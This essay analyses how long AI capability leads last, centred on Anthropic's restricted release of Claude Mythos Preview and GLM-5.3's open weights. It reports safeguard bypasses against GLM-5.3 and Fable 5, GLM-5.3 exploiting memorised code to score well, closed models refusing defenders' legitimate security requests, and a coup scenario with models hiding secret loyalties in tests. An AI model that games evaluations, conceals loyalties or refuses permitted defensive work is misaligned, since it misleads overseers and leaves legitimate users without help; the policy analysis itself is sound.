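Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Secret discoveries are an unusually good test of how long exclusivity lasts, because nobody can have copied them from a publication.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until December 1997. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a secret key that they had agreed on beforehand, so governments had to deliver keys to every ship and embassy. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could give everyone a key that only locks messages and keep the key that unlocks them. Ellis did not know of a mathematical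 operation that would make this practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

By then outsiders had been using the same ideas for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially Cocks's method in April 1977. No evidence has emerged that anyone leaked GCHQ's work. Its lead was almost seven years for the idea and about three years and five months for the working method. For most of the 27 years that GCHQ kept its work secret, the secrecy hid only the fact that it had been first.

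Secrecy probably lasted longer in this case than it would in AI today, because few people outside government studied codes in the early 1970s. Many well-funded AI laboratories now work on the same problems with similar hardware, and their researchers are often former colleagues.

### What an announcement gives away

The history of public-key cryptography also shows how much it helps to know what to look for. Nearly four years passed between Ellis's idea and Cocks's method, and few mathematicians at GCHQ knew of the problem during that time. Cocks recalled solving it in about half an hour once a colleague had described it to him. After Diffie and Hellman published the idea, the MIT group took about five months to find a method.

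An announcement can guide a rival even if it doesn't describe the method, because it reduces the risk that the rival's research will fail. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a 20% chance of working would lose $4 million on average (0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4), so it puts its researchers on something else. Once a competitor shows that the approach works, the laboratory may raise its estimate to 80%, which gives the same project an expected gain of $14 million.

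OpenAI made such an announcement on September 12, 2024, when it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The company did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it did disclose that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so rivals knew which technique to try. It also disclosed that o1 did better with more training and with more computing time per answer, so they knew that investing more in the technique would improve results.

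DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On January 20, 2025, it published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. Epoch AI describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on the starting date. R1 came 46 days after the full release of o1, 130 days after the preview, and about 14 months after Reuters reported in November 2023 on a reasoning breakthrough inside OpenAI, then known as Q*. Later reporting connected that project with o1. So OpenAI may have had the idea to itself for most of a year, while few outsiders knew that it worked, and then lost its advantage within months of showing the result.

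It is unclear how independently DeepSeek developed R1. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. o1's hidden reasoning would have been hard to copy directly, so DeepSeek probably did much of the work itself, guided by OpenAI's announcement.

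A developer that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the model gives up some of its lead in order to warn defenders. Silence can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

### Adding up the ways to lose a lead

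A simple model shows how much security can do when rivals may also make the discovery themselves. Assume that a secret can be lost through several independent channels, such as theft, departing staff and independent discovery, and that channel i has a constant yearly rate λᵢ. The rates then add, as in Commey's model of access to substitutes:

P(still exclusive after t years) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)t)

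The median lead, which the developer has an even chance of exceeding, is the time at which this probability falls to one half:

median lead = ln 2 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

The rates in the following table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. "Leaks" covers every way the secret can leave the developer, including theft and departing staff.

| Situation | Discovery rate per year | Leak rate per year | Median lead |
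|---|---|---|---|
| Many capable rivals | 1.39 | 0.69 | 4 months |
| Many capable rivals, perfect security | 1.39 | 0 | 6 months |
| Few capable rivals | 0.20 | 0.69 | 9 months |
| Few capable rivals, perfect security | 0.20 | 0 | 3 years 6 months |

With many rivals, the total rate is 2.08 per year and the median lead is four months. Stopping every leak would raise the median only to six months, because rivals would still make the discovery themselves. With few rivals, stopping every leak would add more than two and a half years. In general, it multiplies the median lead by 1 + (leak rate ÷ discovery rate). GCHQ's position was like the last row. Today's AI companies are probably closer to the first two rows, at least for capabilities that several of them are pursuing.

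Two extra months may still matter a great deal if defenders use them to repair critical software. Perfect security would also raise the chance that the lead lasts a full year from one in eight to one in four.

Several of the assumptions are false to some degree. A constant rate means the secret is as likely to be lost in the first week as in any later one. At the rates in the first row, it has a 16% chance of being lost in the first month. But a rival that starts after an announcement may need months to train a model, so discovery should be rare at first and become more likely later. Theft may be most likely soon after an announcement, when spies learn there is something to steal.

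The channels also affect one another. An announcement can raise the rates of both theft and discovery. A departing engineer may bring a rival only part of a method, which speeds up the rival's research without immediately ending the lead. A company that says nothing about its work may face a lower discovery rate than the measured lags imply, because those lags were measured on models that rivals had heard about and could often buy access to.

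The rates depend on the adversary, too. For a terrorist group, the discovery rate is the rate at which others reach the capability and publish the weights. If every laboratory that reached it kept its weights private, the developer could keep its lead over terrorists for years, even if rivals caught up within months.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even then, the cost of training a model with the same ability would keep falling. Developers find methods that need less computing power, and each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. If these improvements cut the cost by a factor of g each year, a model that costs K today will cost K/gᵗ after t years. Someone with a budget of B can afford it after:

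t = ln(K/B) / ln g

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. If chips also improve by about a third each year, g, the factor by which the cost falls annually, is close to 4. A model that costs $100 million today would then cost $10 million in about 20 months and $1 million in about 40 months. A small company could pay that, and so could a well-funded criminal organization, though it would still have to find the data and the engineers.

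The cost has sometimes fallen faster. In January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may have trained its model on the answers of stronger models, and a follower doesn't have to repeat most of the leader's failed experiments.

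A given ability also gets cheaper to use. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could now try about 45 targets for what one used to cost.

Withholding cannot keep a fixed level of ability from weaker actors forever, but the best models may be well ahead by the time those actors reach it. Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better methods and chips, so both have exponentially growing effective computing power. Starting from C₀, the frontier developer reaches C₀bᵗ after time t and the other reaches C₀aᵗ, with b greater than a.

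They prove that the performance gap eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, because both developers approach that limit, although the slower one arrives later. On a measure without a limit, assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance P grows so slowly with computing power C that P/(log log C) approaches zero. Otherwise the richer developer keeps a lasting lead, which may even grow.

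The same ability can fall on either side of this line, depending on how it is measured. If a frontier model fails once in 1,000 attempts and a cheaper one fails once in 100, their success rates differ by less than a percentage point, but the cheaper model fails ten times as often. Fogelson and colleagues therefore want policymakers to decide which measure matters before judging whether a gap is closing.

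Recreating a known virus is a fixed task, so a model that gives a beginner reliable instructions is about as useful as a far stronger one. Cheap models would eventually be good enough, so withholding could only delay this danger while people build defenses. In hacking, attackers and defenders compete, so a model that finds flaws the other side has missed stays valuable however good older models become. Defenders with early access to the best models might therefore keep an advantage as long as those models keep improving. But this would not help a hospital that still runs old software with flaws that a cheap model can find.

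### What could lengthen a lead

Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods reach both developers. If leading companies keep more of their methods secret, smaller developers will improve more slowly and leads will lengthen. Computing power probably matters more than methods for the strongest models, and few followers can afford anything close to what the largest cloud companies spend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that those companies will spend $770 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

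American limits on chip exports are meant to keep Chinese laboratories from matching that computing power, but so far they have not produced a lead of years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, although Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. The controls may still have an effect. Much of Ergo's lag exists because the strongest American laboratories do not publish their best weights, and without controls Moonshot might have caught up completely. The controls may also matter more as training runs grow, because smuggled chips and older stock will cover a smaller share of what a frontier model needs.

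AI systems that do AI research could change the estimates most. A company that is four months ahead and uses an unreleased model to work 50% faster would make 18 months of progress in a year. If its rivals continued at their old pace, they would make 12, and the company's lead would grow from four months to ten. If each new model sped up the research further, the lead would grow faster every year.

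This assumes that rivals get no similar help, which is already doubtful. Clark reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, which matched or beat standard tools on the workloads it supported. In a separate 48-hour run, the model designed a chip to run a very small AI model. Moonshot did not report using either result to train its own models. Still, a leader gains only to the extent that its AI models are better at research than its rivals' models, and that difference is small while open-weight models are a few months behind. It would be larger if the leader kept its best models in-house for a year or more. Outsiders could not detect that lead by measuring how far open-weight models trail those on the market, because the models doing the research would never have been released.

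## What a head start bought: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A lead of a few months protects people only if somebody uses the time. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders and asked them to repair important software before attackers had an equally good tool. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 in 2019 to study the risks, but there were no specific repairs to finish during that delay. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the fullest test so far of whether temporarily withholding a model makes people safer.

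### The plan

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose programming skill made it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any computer running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

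Eleven organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic at the launch on April 7. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which brought the total to roughly 200.

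The plan relies on attackers and defenders searching the same code. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker who later gets an equally good model has one fewer to find. Defenders don't need a permanent lead, but three conditions must hold. Different models must find mostly the same flaws, or the attacker's model will find ones the defender's model missed. Users must install the repairs, and programmers must not add new flaws as fast as others remove old ones.

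Anthropic expected the lead to be short. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Emanuel Salmona, who runs a security company, as saying that Anthropic's own people expected such abilities to be broadly available in six to 18 months.

### Twenty weeks

Another closed model came close to matching Mythos Preview almost immediately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. By late June a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI kept the weights of both models private, so criminals could not run them on their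 own machines. A few outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission since April, though apparently for harmless tasks.

The wait for published weights ended with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws by having it practice in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use or modification.

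Defenders therefore had about 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement and the release of these weights, which is shorter than the six-to-18-month estimate. The first partners had somewhat longer, since many had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The organizations that joined in June had about 12 weeks.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large slightly more than half the time, so the result gives no reason to think that Mythos Preview was better at this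 task.

The second test used 100 tasks from open-source projects, each requiring the model to take full control of a running program. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists success rates of 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, never succeeded. The two-point gap is too small to rank the two leaders, but both could do something that models from a few months earlier could not.

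Government testers also found a large improvement. In its September 17 assessment, the US government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

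GLM-5.3 did much less well at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave it 13 scenarios in which an attacker has to get through a simulated network in several dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment that used somewhat different tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 also did worse than Western models on some other security and programming benchmarks (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

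Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may also have come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous, but that memory doesn't help it find a flaw that has always been in the code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

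One of Anthropic's researchers pointed GLM-5.3 at a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of human attention, the model found several unknown flaws, which it could not have remembered from training, and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. An expert ran this test, and a beginner might have got less out of the same model. But the test came about five months after Mythos Preview had searched every major browser, so some flaws that a model of this quality could find had remained despite the head start.

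The models' safeguards differed far more than their abilities. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) repeats The Decoder's caution that these simulations ran no code, so they measured the model's willingness to help and not whether an attack would have worked. Anthropic sells the models that did well in its own comparison, but Irregular, which does not sell them, got a similar result when GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

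### From flaws found to flaws repaired

By early June, Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. That is about 200 for each partner, and it is the main evidence that the head start was useful. But it is a count of discoveries. A discovery protects someone only if the flaw is real, the developer repairs it, the user installs the repair, and an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. The number of flaws that mattered is therefore:

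N = F × c × r × u × a

Here F is the number of reported flaws, c the share that are real, r the share of those that developers repair in time, u the share of users who install the repair, and a the share that attackers would otherwise have exploited. If F is 10,000, c is 90%, r is 50%, u is 80% and a is 10%, the result is 360. These shares are only illustrative, but 360 serious flaws that attackers would have exploited is still a large number. Halving any one of the four shares would halve it, and Anthropic has little control over u and a.

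The second share, r, started close to zero. Developers had already patched the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux when Anthropic described them in April, but Anthropic wrote in a technical post the same day that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. It published cryptographic hashes of many of them so that it could later prove it had known about a flaw without revealing it early. Mozilla, a well-staffed developer, worked quickly. Version 150 of its Firefox browser, also released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

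Few open-source projects have Mozilla's staff. A volunteer who maintains a small program has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Anthropic gave $4 million to organizations that support open-source software, compared with up to $100 million in free use of the model. That free use can support repairs as well as searches, because the model can draft fixes, but a person still has to check them. Anthropic said in April that defending the world's software "might take years", so twenty weeks was unlikely to be enough.

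Details of unrepaired flaws must also be kept secret, and they sometimes leak. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that in October the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, had to schedule emergency repairs for two critical flaws after details leaked. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) reports that somebody posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat the same week. A program that finds thousands of flaws faster than people can repair them creates a long list that many people have to keep confidential.

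Fixing a flaw can also reveal it, because open-source developers often publish the fix in their code some time before they send the update to users, and anyone can study it in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes in Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have had to lure Firefox users to a malicious website. But once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any fix that a Glasswing partner published could help attackers find the flaw, and users who installed updates late were more exposed than before.

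People outside the program also got some of the benefit. A hospital that runs Windows receives Microsoft's security fixes even if it has never used Mythos Preview. But nobody in the program was likely to examine software the hospital had commissioned for itself, or an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. These systems are also the hardest for their owners to fix.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

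Some analysts dismissed the restricted release as marketing, as Nolan reports, and it did draw attention to a product that few people could buy. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But outsiders confirmed the basic claim. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack, a test that wasn't Anthropic's own. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

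Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, complained more specifically that Anthropic had announced thousands of flaws without publishing error rates. Each false alarm takes up a maintainer's time, and a tool that raises too many may be worse than no tool. Anthropic did say that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That is reassuring about the reviewed reports, but it doesn't show how many of the model's initial findings were wrong. Khlaaf's complaint weakens the claim of thousands of flaws more than the case that the model was dangerous, because an attacker can test exploits, discard those that fail, and needs only one that works.

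AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, questioned whether the model was needed. It found that small open-weight models could detect several of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement. But AISLE gave these models the pieces of code that contained the flaws, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part is locating a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that it can be exploited. Someone could write software that feeds a large program to a small model piece by piece, but the restriction was most likely to stop attackers who lack that skill.

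In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks the danger was real but people were worrying about the wrong model. He argues that no single task holds most criminals back, so a better tool for building exploits helps them less than a private assistant that helps with every stage of an attack. GLM-5.2 could already serve as that assistant, and anyone could download it from June 16. If Saxe is right, the lead that mattered for ordinary crime lasted ten weeks, and withholding Mythos Preview did little to lengthen it.

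### Defenders whom the models refused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to use closed models in its defense, but they failed to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, recounts this in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* and says his own team had a similar experience. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker. Ng argues in *When guardrails go wrong* that the attack on Hugging Face shows why open models make defense easier.

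In April, Anthropic planned to add new safeguards to its public models before selling any model as strong as Mythos Preview. It foresaw that these safeguards would block some legitimate security work, and promised that the affected professionals could apply for an exemption. But a company under attack cannot wait for approval. Hugging Face, a large company with its own AI experts, still had to switch to a Chinese open-weight model. A small company without such experts might not have known what to switch to.

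The case does not show that publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would have been better. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, a weaker model, and attackers could use any open-weight model that Hugging Face could. The safeguards on closed models failed to distinguish defenders from attackers, and a developer could improve them without publishing any weights. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, Anthropic opened a larger verification program with three levels of access and fewer blocked requests, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

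### No grave attack that anyone could trace

In early October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, pointed out that little seemed to have changed since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In April, people had described Mythos Preview as something close to a weapon. GLM-5.3 had now reached the same level and anyone could download it, but after more than a month nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated an existing rise in security incidents rather than caused a sudden jump.

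Two weeks later, critical flaws and break-ins came so quickly that people began to speak of "Black October". Besides the two PHP flaws, there was one in the programming platform GitLab that had existed since 2014 and received the highest possible severity score, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026). *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China used the PHP flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and break into a network connected to the US government. Microsoft blamed another Chinese-aligned group for a campaign against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organizations. The attackers used an openly available tool that runs AI agents, and in some cases they gained privileged access in less than three hours.

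On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and admitted that he should have said more clearly what he meant by "fine". He now expected an expensive period in which the whole industry changes how it works with software. In the news as he wrote was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI later blamed on North Korea. The hackers had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools.

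None of these reports names GLM-5.3 as the cause, but investigators would have trouble telling if it were. Z.ai has no record of what people do with the model on their own machines, and a finished exploit may not show which model wrote it. Microsoft could identify the attackers' tool, but such tools can usually run on several models. According to Blanco, Lambert also observed that public reports trace most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. We would expect this even if attackers used open and closed models equally, because only the developers of closed models can see how their models are used.

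So the lack of a traced attack is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has not made ordinary hacking more common. It is stronger evidence against the worst predictions, because everyone would have noticed if criminals had used the model to shut down hospitals or banks across a country, even if no one could identify the model. By late October the damage was serious but well short of that. Lambert is probably right that a model like this does not cause a collapse within two months, but his evidence would not yet include attacks that take longer to plan or quiet data theft.

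His claim about April is harder to defend. Defenders had spent 20 weeks searching for flaws with a comparable model before GLM-5.3 arrived, whereas an April leak would have given attackers the same tool on the first day. A quiet September could mean that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as people feared, or that the repairs worked. A free replica of GPT-2 helped to settle whether that model was dangerous, but Mythos Preview had no similar test because nobody could download a model as good between April and August.

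### How to tell success from failure

Researchers could still use GLM-5.3 to measure much of what the head start achieved. They would run it with equal effort on the versions of a piece of software in use in early April and late August. If it found 100 flaws in the April version and 70 of them were still there in August, developers would have fixed 30% of the flaws that an attacker with this model would have found. Some of those fixes would have happened anyway, so the researchers would also need to test similar software that no Glasswing partner had examined. If 10% of the flaws in that software disappeared over the same period, the researchers could attribute the other 20 percentage points to Glasswing.

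The restriction succeeded if the software that partners examined improved much faster than comparable software they did not examine, if most users had installed the fixes by the time the weights came out, and if attackers have since done less damage through the first group than through the second. It failed if both groups improved at about the same rate, or if attackers obtained Mythos Preview or an equally capable model well before August. It also failed if defenders whom Anthropic left out lost more than the partners gained, for example because they could not find and fix flaws in systems that nobody else was examining.

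The evidence so far suggests a modest success. Mozilla's 271 repairs reached users months before GLM-5.3 existed, and other partners found thousands of flaws they could begin to repair. But Anthropic had hoped to give defenders "a durable advantage", and there is little sign of one. A researcher could still find new browser flaws with GLM-5.3 in a day, and in October widely used programs turned out to contain critical flaws more than a decade old. Lawfare concluded in the summer that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. A delay can help with that work, but Anthropic could decide only who started early, and the delay's value depends on how many repairs people finish before it ends.

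## How withholding concentrates control

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose which organizations could search the world's software for flaws with the best tool available, and everyone else had to rely on them. Critics of withholding would object to this even if Anthropic had chosen perfectly. They worry about concentration of control, a situation in which a few people decide who may use the strongest AI systems, and for what. Their argument has four premises:

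1. Exclusive use of a strong model brings economic, military or political power.
2. Withholding makes use exclusive and lets the keeper choose who shares it.
3. Existing checks, such as courts, legislatures and competitors, do not bind the keeper.
4. Wider release would spread the power.

Concentrated control matters even when the people who hold it mean well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and calls many leaders of today's laboratories thoughtful and serious. But he writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's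 assumption that "the decision was theirs to make".

### What exclusive use is worth

Even a brief advantage can be valuable. Bostrom noted in 2017 that whoever first learns that an important technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge. In April 2026, Anthropic knew of thousands of unpatched software flaws. There is no sign that it misused them, but an intelligence agency with the same list could have broken into computers around the world.

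*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, describes a much larger danger. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a government, including an established democracy. The AI systems it considers are more capable than people at most relevant work, and well beyond the models of 2025. The report describes three routes to such a takeover.

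One way AI could help a leader seize power is by replacing human cooperation. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders. Any of them may refuse or warn others, and a leader who expects this may never try. If AI systems and robots do the same work and obey only the leader, nobody is left to refuse. A government could end up with such forces without planning a coup, by automating its military to keep up with a rival and building the systems to obey whoever is at the top.

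Hidden loyalties are another route to control. The head of an AI project could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. The model could then act on its real instructions after the army or a ministry installs it. If it also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might control AI that outperforms everyone else at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. They could use it to gain power step by step until they could stage a coup.

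Only exclusive access depends directly on withholding. A general could replace soldiers with systems built from an open-weight model. Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders search it for hidden loyalties, which would make discovery more likely but not certain, because nobody can reliably find a hidden loyalty by inspecting weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest systems among several independent groups, which is much narrower access than giving everyone the weights.

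### The restriction of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly people can lose access to a closed model. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

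Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, defending the government, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It also reports Anthropic's reply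 that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the restriction denied attackers almost nothing. But Anthropic had a stake in the results because its product was off the market, and officials could reasonably have feared that people who found one bypass within days would soon find worse ones.

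Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing center. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell what evaluation Kessler meant.

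### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, analyzes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department notify a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once. Kessler told the committee that it does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

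The department had never used export controls this way, and lawyers saw two weaknesses. The rule on military intelligence concerns a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, because someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives answers but not the weights. The department had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

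The government could answer that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to exporting it, because the laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, considered the legal theory plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026).

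### Who holds the switch

Lutnick relaxed the restriction on June 26, before anyone outside the negotiations had forced him to. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he announced that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn" for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

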